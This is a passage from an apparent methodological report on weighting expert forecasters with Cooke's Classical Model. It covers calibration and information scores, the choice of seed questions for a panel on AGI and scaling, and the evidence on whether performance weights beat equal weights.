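Models are more useful before the human panel meets. In one of the repeated studies, on ransomware, the models' estimates differed systematically from the experts'. Lorenz and Fritz read the reasons given and traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question. They got consistent estimates when they ran it again with clearer instructions. A planner can test a draft of the target question this way in an afternoon and rewrite it before taking up any expert's time.

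## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

After collecting a separate forecast from each panellist, the planner has to decide how much weight to give each forecast. Reputation is a poor guide. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead tests experts on questions that the analyst can check. Those whose stated uncertainty fits the results get more weight on the question that nobody can check yet.

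The method comes from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor risk, the Rasmussen Report, along with its experts' raw estimates. Cooke recalls in the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021) that the wide differences between those estimates raised the questions of how to combine expert estimates and how to check them. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs first proposed scoring experts against data in 1988. Nuclear studies in the 1990s standardised the procedure, and analysts have since applied it to volcanoes, ice sheets and public health.

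Cooke treats combining expert forecasts as an engineering problem. The axioms of probability don't determine how to combine them, so the analyst chooses an objective and looks for a method that meets it well. The experts agree to the scoring rule in advance, but none has to adopt the combined forecast as their own opinion. That suits a panel on scaling, whose members might accept a common test long before they agree on a forecast.

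### From stated ranges to weights

*Elicitation in the Classical Model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) defines a seed question as one from the experts' own field whose true answer the analyst knows or will know, but the experts do not. For each seed question, an expert gives a median estimate and the two values they believe the true answer has a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below.

Suppose that in December 2024 an expert was 95% sure that the combined annualised revenue (one month's sales times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be no more than $28 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the true figure as $30.4 billion. One such miss doesn't show that the expert is poorly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated expert should have one on about every twentieth question. The test is whether misses occur as often as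 the expert's probabilities imply.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many seeds, a calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest bin, 45% between the 5% value and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% value, and 5% in the highest bin. In symbols, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts where the answers really fell and calculates:

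T = 2N Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of seeds and s is the observed share of answers in a bin. The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones, and it grows as they diverge.

If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (the four shares add to one, so only three can vary freely). The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a T at least as large as the observed one, and so fit the answers at least as badly. This score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

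Asking for three values prevents experts from giving vague answers like "unlikely", and counting bins lets the analyst score questions in dollars, hours and percentages together. T detects overconfidence, which puts too many answers in the outer bins, and bias, which puts too many on one side. T does not measure how far the true answer is from the expert's values, so revenue of $300 billion would have counted against the expert above as much as $30.4 billion did.

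T also does little to penalize vagueness. If an expert's ranges are so wide that no answer could fall outside them, and ten answers happen to fall five above and five below the expert's medians, the expert's statistical accuracy is 0.55. That is a respectable score, even though the expert has given almost no information. The model therefore needs an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's ranges are compared with a flat background range.

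To build the background range for a seed, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values that any expert gave, stretches the interval to include the true answer if necessary, and adds 10% of its width at each end. The expert's information on that seed is then:

I = Σ p ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the background range that each bin covers. The information score is the average of I over all the seeds. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives examples on a range from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, so halving the width adds roughly 0.6. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 has a range three times as wide as the first expert's but scores almost the same, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

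The background range depends on the whole panel, so one panellist with an extreme forecast can stretch it. This makes everyone else look more informative and shrinks the relative differences between them. When the panel's values span more than four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane advise measuring widths on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts of training compute could easily vary that much.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, subject to a cut-off α:

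weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at least α; otherwise zero

Accuracy dominates this product. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix based on Cooke's courses, calls accuracy a "fast" function and information a "slow" one. Within a study, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. So information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated, and an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving precise estimates.

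The cut-off keeps experts from gaining by giving absurdly narrow ranges. Without it, an expert might accept a terrible accuracy score and make up for it with a high information score, which has no upper limit in principle. With the cut-off, an expert who answers many seeds gets the best expected score only by stating honest beliefs. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) cites critics who object that the accuracy score does not have this property by itself. Cooke's proof applies to the product of the accuracy and information scores with the cut-off, and only in the long run. Ten or fifteen seeds are too few for that, so a planner should ask for honest answers and not assume that the formula guarantees them.

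To choose α, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off and combines the experts who meet it. The analyst then scores each combination on the seeds as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination has the highest product. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, this method gave all the weight to a single expert. Usually that was because adding a second expert did not improve on the best one, rather than because the others' judgments were worthless. Experts with zero weight still help to set the background ranges.

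Finally, the analyst combines the experts' distributions in a linear pool, which is their weighted average:

F(x) = Σ w F_e(x)

F_e(x) is the probability expert e assigns to the true value being x or lower, and w is that expert's weight. If an expert with 70% of the weight gives an event a 10% chance and another with the remaining 30% gives it a 60% chance, the pooled probability is 25%.

Averaging the experts' three values directly, instead of using the linear pool, hides disagreement. In Hanea and Nane's example, three experts answer (5, 15, 25), (40, 50, 60) and (70, 85, 90), with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Averaging the values gives a 90% range of 13.5 to 33.5, which ends below the ranges that two of the three experts gave. The linear pool gives about a 22% chance to values above 40. When a panel is split between AGI in 2029 and no AGI at all, the planner needs to see the probability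 on both sides of the split.

One variant recalculates the weights for each question, using only the expert's information on that question. An expert who gives wide ranges for chip costs then has less influence on that question and keeps full influence on the others. This works only if experts can tell which subjects they know well.

### Three invented experts

An illustrative panel has three experts, A, B and C, who answer ten seeds. The example leaves out the cut-off.

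| Expert | True answers per bin, lowest to highest | T | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| B | 0, 4, 4, 2 | 3.66 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| C | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

For expert A, the calculation of T is:

T = 20 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)) = 0.89

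The products add up to about 1.20, and dividing each one by that total gives the weights.

C gives the most precise answers of the three but receives almost no weight. C's information score is 1.8 times A's, and C's ranges are less than half as wide if the two experts' ranges have similar shapes. But four of the ten answers exceeded C's 95% values, which would happen to a calibrated expert in about one in a thousand such tests. C's accuracy score is therefore nearly 140 times lower than A's, and C would need an information score of about 140 to match A's weight. The highest information score in the older studies that Hanea and Nane examined was 3.81.

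C's score is poor, but C would still rank in the better half of the 322 experts in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, because more than half of them had a statistical accuracy below 0.005. The score shows that C's ranges were too narrow and too low, not that C knows less about AI than A does. C might have scored well with the same knowledge if C's ranges had reflected the limits of that knowledge more honestly, which is why analysts give experts practice questions before the real ones.

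The gap between A and B means much less than their weights suggest. Their counts differ by a single seed, whose answer fell in A's lowest bin and B's highest. If B's counts had matched A's, B's weight would have been 0.54 and A's 0.45. Hanea and Nane warn against interpreting small differences between scores above about 0.05. They describe two experts who give identical ranges on ten seeds, except that four of one expert's medians exactly equal the true answers. An exact match counts in the bin below the median, so that expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83.

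With ten seeds, 0.83 is the highest possible score, because ten answers cannot divide into shares of exactly 5% and 45%. An expert needs at least 20 seeds to score 1. The chi-square curve is also a rough approximation with only ten seeds. On this evidence, a planner can be fairly confident that C is worse calibrated than A and B, but has no good reason to prefer A to B, even though the formula ranks A higher.

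### How many seeds, and of what kind

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, provided that there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts have at least a day. Williams and colleagues cite harsher critics, who calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, more than any panellist will supply. Cooke limits one-on-one interviews to four hours, which he calls gruelling. A planner can reasonably ask for about 15 to 20 seed questions at most, which is enough to distinguish excellent experts from mediocre ones but not from good ones.

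Most of the work comes before the panel meets. *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) lists thirteen steps, and seven come before the first interview, including finding the seed questions and testing them on a few people. Anyone who helps write the seed questions has to stay off the panel.

General-knowledge questions, such as Colson and Cooke's example of the population of Venice, make poor seed questions. Experts do no better than laypeople on them, and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field. For a panel on scaling, the equivalent would be asking how many parameters an old language model had. That tests memory, and an AI expert can have a poor memory for numbers. A good seed question makes the expert weigh several uncertain things at once, as the target question does.

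The best seed questions require predictions about the same subject as the target questions. A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, which Colson and Cooke describe, came close to this. Nine experts estimated the fish catch, angling days and related quantities for 2006 before the official reports came out. For the target questions, they estimated the same quantities for 2025, with and without the invasive species. All nine had strong credentials, but their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion.

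A panel on AGI can't match that design, because if AGI arrives in 2050, there will be none to count in 2027. Its seed questions have to come from neighbouring subjects such as benchmark scores and revenue. Hanea and Nane rate predictions from an adjacent subject as "reasonably desirable", the same rating they give questions about past events in the target's own subject. The time span also differs, and someone who is well calibrated about the next three months may still be badly calibrated about the next 24 years.

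Another mismatch, between question formats, is easier to reduce. Hanea and Nane say that seeds and target questions should have exactly the same format, but the rewritten AAAI question asks for probabilities, while the seeds ask for ranges. The planner can instead ask for the year in which AGI will first exist, as 5%, 50% and 95% values, and read the chances by 2035 and 2050 off the resulting curve. An expert who sees more than a 5% chance that AGI never arrives cannot give a 95% year, so the interviewer should first ask how likely AGI is to arrive at all, and then ask for the years assuming it does. Part (c), the chance that scaling is what leads to AGI, remains a plain probability, so applying the weights to it assumes that experts who are good at stating ranges are also good at stating probabilities.

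### Candidate seeds for the scaling dispute

A panel that answers in December 2026 could use questions like these, all of which resolve within a few months.

| Subject | Draft seed question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | What will be the best single-attempt score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath on 31 March 2027? | Scores bunch up near 100% |
| Task length | What is the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have reported by 31 March 2027? | METR changes the set of tasks |
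| Training cost | What will Epoch AI estimate that the most expensive single training run of 2026 cost? | Experts think of a whole family of models |
| Revenue | What was Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026? | Employees know the answer |
| Adoption | What percentage of firms will report using AI in the official business survey for early 2027? | "Using AI" covers a chatbot and a redesigned factory |
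| Scientific results | What percentage of a random sample of mathematics papers from January 2027 will credit AI with a main idea? | Authors differ in what they admit |

A seed question about a benchmark has to specify how many attempts count. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains why the organisers of one survey rejected a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks. The score used the best of five attempts by OpenAI's model, and engineers at work don't usually have an answer key to show which attempt is best. Answers can also change after scoring. Epoch AI first gave the best 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. If an expert's 95th percentile was 70%, that revision would have changed the forecast from a hit to a miss.

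Benchmarks near their ceiling barely distinguish between experts, since everyone puts the answer between 95% and 100%. Some experts then give 100% as their 95% value, which leaves no possible score above it for the remaining 5% of probability. Small counts cause a similar problem. If an expert's best guess for the number of famous open problems solved next quarter is one, only zero is lower, so there is no sensible 5% value. The draft question on scientific results therefore asks for a percentage of papers.

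Task length seems well suited to seed questions because it is a continuous number with a recognised source for the answer, but the scale is uneven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed 80% of the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An expert who extrapolates a steady doubling time may score well on one part of the scale and badly on the next for reasons that have little to do with judgement.

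*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure as they grow. A seed question about task length should specify the version of the test and what happens if METR replaces it.

Timing can also spoil a seed question. In April and May, Forecasting Research asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Anyone who answered after that had an advantage unrelated to skill, so a planner should collect all seed answers before the next scheduled release of data.

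Forecasts on seed questions about revenue depend heavily on the background figure in the question. The 2025 survey gave forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 closer to $6.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, forecast about $17 billion by multiplying the baseline by a growth rate. Much of her error came from the baseline, and scoring should not penalise an expert for trusting the analyst's arithmetic. Anthropic has since become a listed company, so its accounts are now a better source than press reports.

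Insiders are a particular difficulty in this field. A panellist who works at Anthropic may know its revenue and its next benchmark scores, and would get credit for calibration merely by reading internal messages. The analyst should drop seed questions like these for everyone, since scores are comparable only if all the experts face the same questions. Questions about the past, unlike predictions, also need supervision, because panellists can look up the answers. Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present, at least by video, whenever experts answer them.

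Planners can also use published forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra gave 20%, 50% and 80% values for several quantities at the end of the year, including combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($60 billion, $110 billion and $300 billion) and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem (1%, 2% and 7%). The Classical Model can use these values if the analyst changes the expected shares to (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). The wider outer bins help when there are few seeds, because the analyst expects two out of ten answers in each, rather than half an answer. However, the analyst learns less about how an expert handles extreme outcomes.

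### How the choice of seeds can favour one camp

Experts who expected slow progress tend to score badly on seed questions about what AI can do. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles, rose from 35% to 82%, while the median forecast in the 2025 survey was 62%. Someone who thought language models were close to their limits would probably have set their 95th percentile well below 82%. Scoring a panel on a dozen such questions would give most of the weight to people who expect AGI soon.

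Seed questions about AI's effects on the wider world tend to penalise experts who expected fast change. The same survey's median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%, so forecasters who expected more than 5% were far off. Questions about practical tasks can have the same effect. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra judged in August that AI was well ahead of the January forecasts in mathematics but nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Seed questions on these two topics would lower the accuracy scores of experts who expected competent AI event planners in 2026, as well as those who expected no progress in research mathematics.

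This pattern has exceptions, and planners who ignore them will balance their seeds badly. Revenue is a deployment measure, yet it penalised caution. Most of the survey's respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 or soon after, and their median forecast of $16 billion was still only about half the true figure. Capability seeds can also penalise enthusiasm. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes very fast progress. The project's later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reports that OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure for 2025, but that progress across all the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

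Even when capability seeds come from one organisation's tests, they can favour either camp. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks and found continued exponential growth where software can check the answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A seed on task length would probably have favoured the fast camp, and one on the number of useful designs would probably have favoured the slow camp.

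The choice of questions can change the weights greatly. Suppose expert C's four misses in the illustrative panel were all on one kind of question, such as benchmark scores, and the analyst had asked four adoption questions instead. If the correct answers had fallen just below C's medians on two of the new questions and just above on the other two, C's counts would be (0, 4, 6, 0) and C's accuracy would be 0.47 instead of 0.006. With the other scores unchanged, C's weight would rise from 1% to 42%, slightly more than A's, even though no expert had changed an opinion about AGI.

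A planner can reduce this risk by having one drafter from each camp write half of the seeds and letting each veto questions that seem irrelevant. It is better to ask each drafter which answers their camp expects and keep the questions on which the camps differ. Equal numbers of capability and deployment questions are not enough, given how revenue behaved. The planner should limit the number of benchmark questions in any case, because one strong new model tends to raise many benchmark scores together, so ten benchmark seeds provide fewer than ten independent tests.

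Some seeds should address the link between test results and useful work. Epoch AI points out that people who expect AGI late don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Some, like Ege Erdil, think benchmarks are a weaker sign of what is coming. An expert with that view and an expert who expects AGI in 2029 could give the same answers to every benchmark seed and earn the same weight, yet disagree about when AGI will arrive. METR's test-design exercise addresses their disagreement more directly, and so would a seed about the share of AI-written code changes that a large software project accepts without rewriting.

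The planner should publish the list of seed questions, with the reason for each, before any panellist answers. An analyst who already knows the panellists' views can steer the result just by choosing the questions.

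## Does weighting experts by score beat a simple average?

Giving every expert the same weight requires only the interviews. Performance weights also require seed questions, more of each expert's time and an analyst who can explain the scores, so they are worth using only if they produce better forecasts. In past studies they usually did, mainly by narrowing the ranges, though with some loss of statistical accuracy. Some panels showed no gain.

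### Hiding some of the seeds

The ideal test would compare both combined forecasts with the true answers to the target questions. Analysts can rarely do this, because they turn to experts when nobody can observe the answers in time, so they test the two methods on the seed questions instead.

The simplest comparison scores both methods on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights had a higher product of statistical accuracy and information than the simple average in 32 of the studies. This is weak evidence because the analysts had fitted the weights to the same questions.

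Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst hides some of the seeds, calculates the weights from the rest, and scores both methods on the hidden ones. Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights. With ten seeds there are 45 ways to choose the eight, so they tried all 45 and averaged the scores. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. But the performance-weighted score was typically only 1.4 times the equal-weighted score on hidden seeds, compared with 3.4 times on the seeds that set the weights.

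On hidden seed questions, performance weights had about three-quarters the statistical accuracy of equal weights but about twice the information score. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. A company planning its stock levels might welcome the narrower range even with some loss of accuracy, but a safety planner may not, since AGI arriving outside the forecast range could do far more harm than an unnecessarily wide range.

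The result also depends on how many seeds the analyst hides, as these figures from Colson and Cooke show.

| Share of seeds used to set weights | Studies won, out of 33 | Typical ratio of scores | Chance of so many wins if the methods were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 | 4% |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 | 0.2% |

They defend the 80% split because weights based on only a few questions are unstable, while weights based on 80% of the seed questions resemble those the study would use. That is reasonable, but it means their headline figure comes from one of the most favourable splits. The upper rows matter to anyone considering using fewer seed questions. With ten seeds, those rows correspond to setting the weights from two to five questions, where the advantage is small or uncertain.

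### Is it skill or luck?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on hidden seeds in 42 of the studies. The 49 studies include the earlier 33, so this is not a separate confirmation, but if the earlier results stood, performance weights must have done better in all 16 new studies. Average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5, so neither method did badly.

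Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts' scores were just luck, such as an expert being tired or the analyst happening to pick awkward questions. For each study, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each question among imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. Shuffling spreads the bad answers around, which greatly lowers the good experts' scores and barely raises the bad experts' scores. If the differences were luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of panels.

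They argue that anyone who rejects luck as the explanation must also reject the claim that equal weights are at least as good. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even when ten questions measure the differences too crudely for the weights to help. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a plain average beats weights that are optimal in theory, because the analyst has to estimate the weights from limited data.

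The measurement is crude. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 14% chance of getting the higher accuracy score with ten seed questions, and a 24% chance with five. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time is hard to tell from a perfectly calibrated one even with 50 seed questions.

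### Clemen's objections

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen first tested how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), Lin and Cheng applied the same technique to 40 studies and found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights. That result is hard to interpret because Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's scores and those in the original studies.

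Cooke's main reply is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it always shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about the removed question. He illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have predicted equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, and the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

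The bias is real, and it should also affect the 80% split to some extent. To avoid it, Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the seeds in each of 13 studies with at least 16 seeds into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that treats the two halves of a study as independent even though they share the same experts. Counted by study, performance weights won both halves in nine, lost both in two and split the other two. In the 11 studies where one method won both halves, the probability of performance weights winning at least nine by chance is about 3%. That still favours performance weights, but much less strongly.

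Another objection is that these comparisons evaluate performance weights with the same score used to set them. Clemen suggested measuring how close the combined median comes to the truth. Cooke answered that the method is meant to produce good ranges rather than good point estimates, and that weights based on a score do not automatically perform best on that score. He also acknowledged that an earlier comparison of medians had found no significant difference.

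Later data are more favourable to weighting. Cooke and colleagues compared three kinds of point forecast on 570 of the seed questions. Simply averaging the experts' medians typically gave 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool's median, and 1.46 times the error of the equal-weighted pool's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for full ranges and pooling them. Weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and this comparison did not hide any seeds. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues did hide seeds, and found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth in 74% of predictions.

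Clemen also asked whether the scheme gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. It doesn't, because an expert can make deliberate errors cancel out in the bin counts. Suppose an expert knows only that ten quantities all lie between 11 and 89, on background ranges from 0 to 100. Honest answers would be about 15, 50 and 85, with an information score of 0.12. The expert could instead answer 10, 11 and 90 on five questions and 10, 89 and 90 on the other five. Half the true answers would fall above the stated medians and half below. Statistical accuracy would be 0.55, information about 1.4 and their product about 0.77, close to the 0.83 of expert A in the illustrative panel. A facilitator who asked for reasons would soon notice, but a planner who collects answers through an online form might not.

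Cooke replies that scoring each question separately and adding up the results has a worse defect. He imagines two people who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, using every probability from 5% to 95% equally often. When the first forecaster says 35%, it rains 35% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when the second gives a higher one, it always does. A standard rule that rewards honesty on each question gives the second forecaster the better score, 0.835 against 0.665, despite the badly wrong probabilities. The example is less damaging than Cooke suggests, since anyone who knew the second forecaster's record could tell from each forecast whether it would rain. But there is no such record for AGI, so a planner has to take the stated probabilities more or less at face value. Calibration therefore deserves more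 emphasis there than in weather forecasting.

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) avoids part of the problem by adapting a score from weather and epidemic forecasting. The score uses the exact position of each true answer within an expert's distribution, not just its bin. Weights based on it perform about as well as the Classical Model's on both statistical accuracy and the error of the median. But the score ignores consistent bias, so an expert whose medians are always slightly too low gets the same score as one whose errors are the same size but fall equally on both sides. Consistent bias is one of the main things a planner wants to detect in a panel divided over the speed of AI progress.

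The same paper found that giving an accurate median is a lasting skill, but only weakly related to giving well-calibrated ranges. So the expert with the best single guess about next year's AI revenue may be the wrong person to ask about the chance of an extreme result.

### Would an experiment settle it?

The dispute resumed in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to help much, because it is so hard to measure expertise reliably. Cooke (2015), in a reply under the same title, objected that they had not used the large public record of experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experimental evidence could settle the question.

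Cooke's complaint is fair, since the record bears directly on whether weighting helps, but Bolger and Rowe have a point about the record's limits. In these studies, the same analysts usually wrote both the questions used to set the weights and the questions used to test them, and the experts answered both sets in the same sitting. Cross-validation can show that a score on some seed questions predicts performance on similar ones, but not that it predicts performance on a target question of a different kind. An experiment could show this by assigning people to groups at random and waiting for the answers to real target questions.

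Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, found a modest gain from weighting experts by performance. They had 58 people, randomly assigned to eight groups, answer 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. The median group had a statistical accuracy of 0.36 both under equal weights and under performance weights with an optimised cut-off, while the information score rose from 1.14 to about 1.6. In some groups, though, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of the median individual. The researchers scored both methods on the same questions they used to set the weights, so the gain may be overstated. They conclude that performance weights can help, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance.

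They also found it hard to write seed questions about the reef that would be answered within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it intensively. Cooke and colleagues accept that seeds take time but say that most of the effort in any study goes into making the questions clear, which the planner has to do anyway. They think it is harder to find analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it. A planner with a small budget may therefore prefer equal weights, which need no seeds and were a safer choice in the reef study than picking one expert by reputation.

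### Experts divided over melting ice

The closest precedent for a panel on AGI may be forecasting how much the ice sheets will add to sea level. The quantity matters to every coastal city, the answer is decades away, and scientists disagree about it. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024) reports that in the years after the UN climate panel's 2013 report, researchers came to recognise severe limits on what ice-sheet models could predict. According to *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (2018), assessments of future sea-level rise have diverged in recent decades even as models and physical understanding improved. The same could happen with AGI, so planners shouldn't postpone decisions in the hope that experts will converge.

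Analysts have used the Classical Model on this question at least twice. The first panel had ten experts and 11 seeds, and the optimised weights gave all the weight to one expert. On the seeds used to set the weights, this combination scored 0.62, against 0.25 for equal weights. But when Colson and Cooke cross-validated the result by holding back a fifth of the seeds, performance weights scored 12% lower than equal weights, so the first comparison was not a sound reason to base the whole forecast on one expert.

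Two outside scientists, de Vries and van de Wal, challenged how that study had combined its experts' judgments. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied by testing the alternative of averaging the experts' values, which hides their disagreement. It gave poorly calibrated ranges in 18 of the 33 studies. What is averaged can therefore matter more than how the experts are weighted.

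The second panel met in 2018, and its results appeared in 2019. It had 20 experts and 16 seeds, about as many seeds as most panels will tolerate, yet its weights were still unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for each of the 560 ways of leaving out three seeds. Eight experts received weight in at least one recalculation, and for seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

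Nane and Cooke's analysis of the same panel suggests one reason. They recorded where each true answer fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts for less than 2%. On one seed question, the true answer was below the 5th percentile of 15 of the 20 experts' distributions. Weighting can't correct an error that nearly the whole panel shares. The 2% figure understates how much the experts differed, because it compares their average positions. An expert who is far too high half the time and far too low the other half has the same average as a well-calibrated one.

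AI forecasters make shared errors too. When a single model release beats every expert's 95th percentile for a benchmark, that seed question lowers all their scores and does little to show whose forecasts are more reliable. The weights then depend on the few seed questions where the experts' results differ, and removing two or three of those can change which expert gets the most weight.

### When weighting pays

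Weighting helps most when the panel includes at least one clearly accurate expert. In the 49 studies, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights on hidden seeds when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high when it was below 0.5. In a study that Colson and Cooke label San Diego, the best expert's accuracy was just 0.03. Performance weights comfortably beat equal weights there on the seeds used to set them, but scored less than half as high as equal weights on hidden seeds.

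Small panels are more likely to have no well-calibrated expert. About three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail a conventional test of calibration at the 5% level. If panellists were drawn at random from this group, a panel of four would have about a 32% chance of containing nobody who passed, and a panel of ten about 6%. A planner can recruit more people, but cannot know whether any are well calibrated before scoring them.

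The seed questions also have to resemble the target question. Hemming and colleagues point out that nobody knows how different they can be before scores on the seeds stop predicting performance on the target. A panel on scaling has seeds much less like its target than the Great Lakes study did, and the 49 studies don't test a difference that large.

In the illustrative panel, expert A's accuracy of 0.83 meets the condition about the best expert, as far as we can tell from ten seeds. Before using the weights, the planner can run the cross-validation on this panel's own seeds. Colson and Cooke suggest that if performance weights beat equal weights on the seeds used to set them but lose on the hidden ones, equal weights may be the better choice for that study. The planner should commit to this rule before seeing anyone's AGI forecast, so that nobody can choose weights to get the answer they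 prefer.

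## What the track records of AI forecasters can and cannot show

Several groups published forecasts about AI long enough ago that some can now be checked. A planner whose panellists took part can score them on those forecasts without a new interview. Even if they didn't, the records give some idea of the mistakes AI forecasters make. Most panels expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, while the best-known scenario of fast progress predicted events too early. But the panels' forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, and the forecasts that can be scored are less independent of one another than they look.

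### The 2022 tournament

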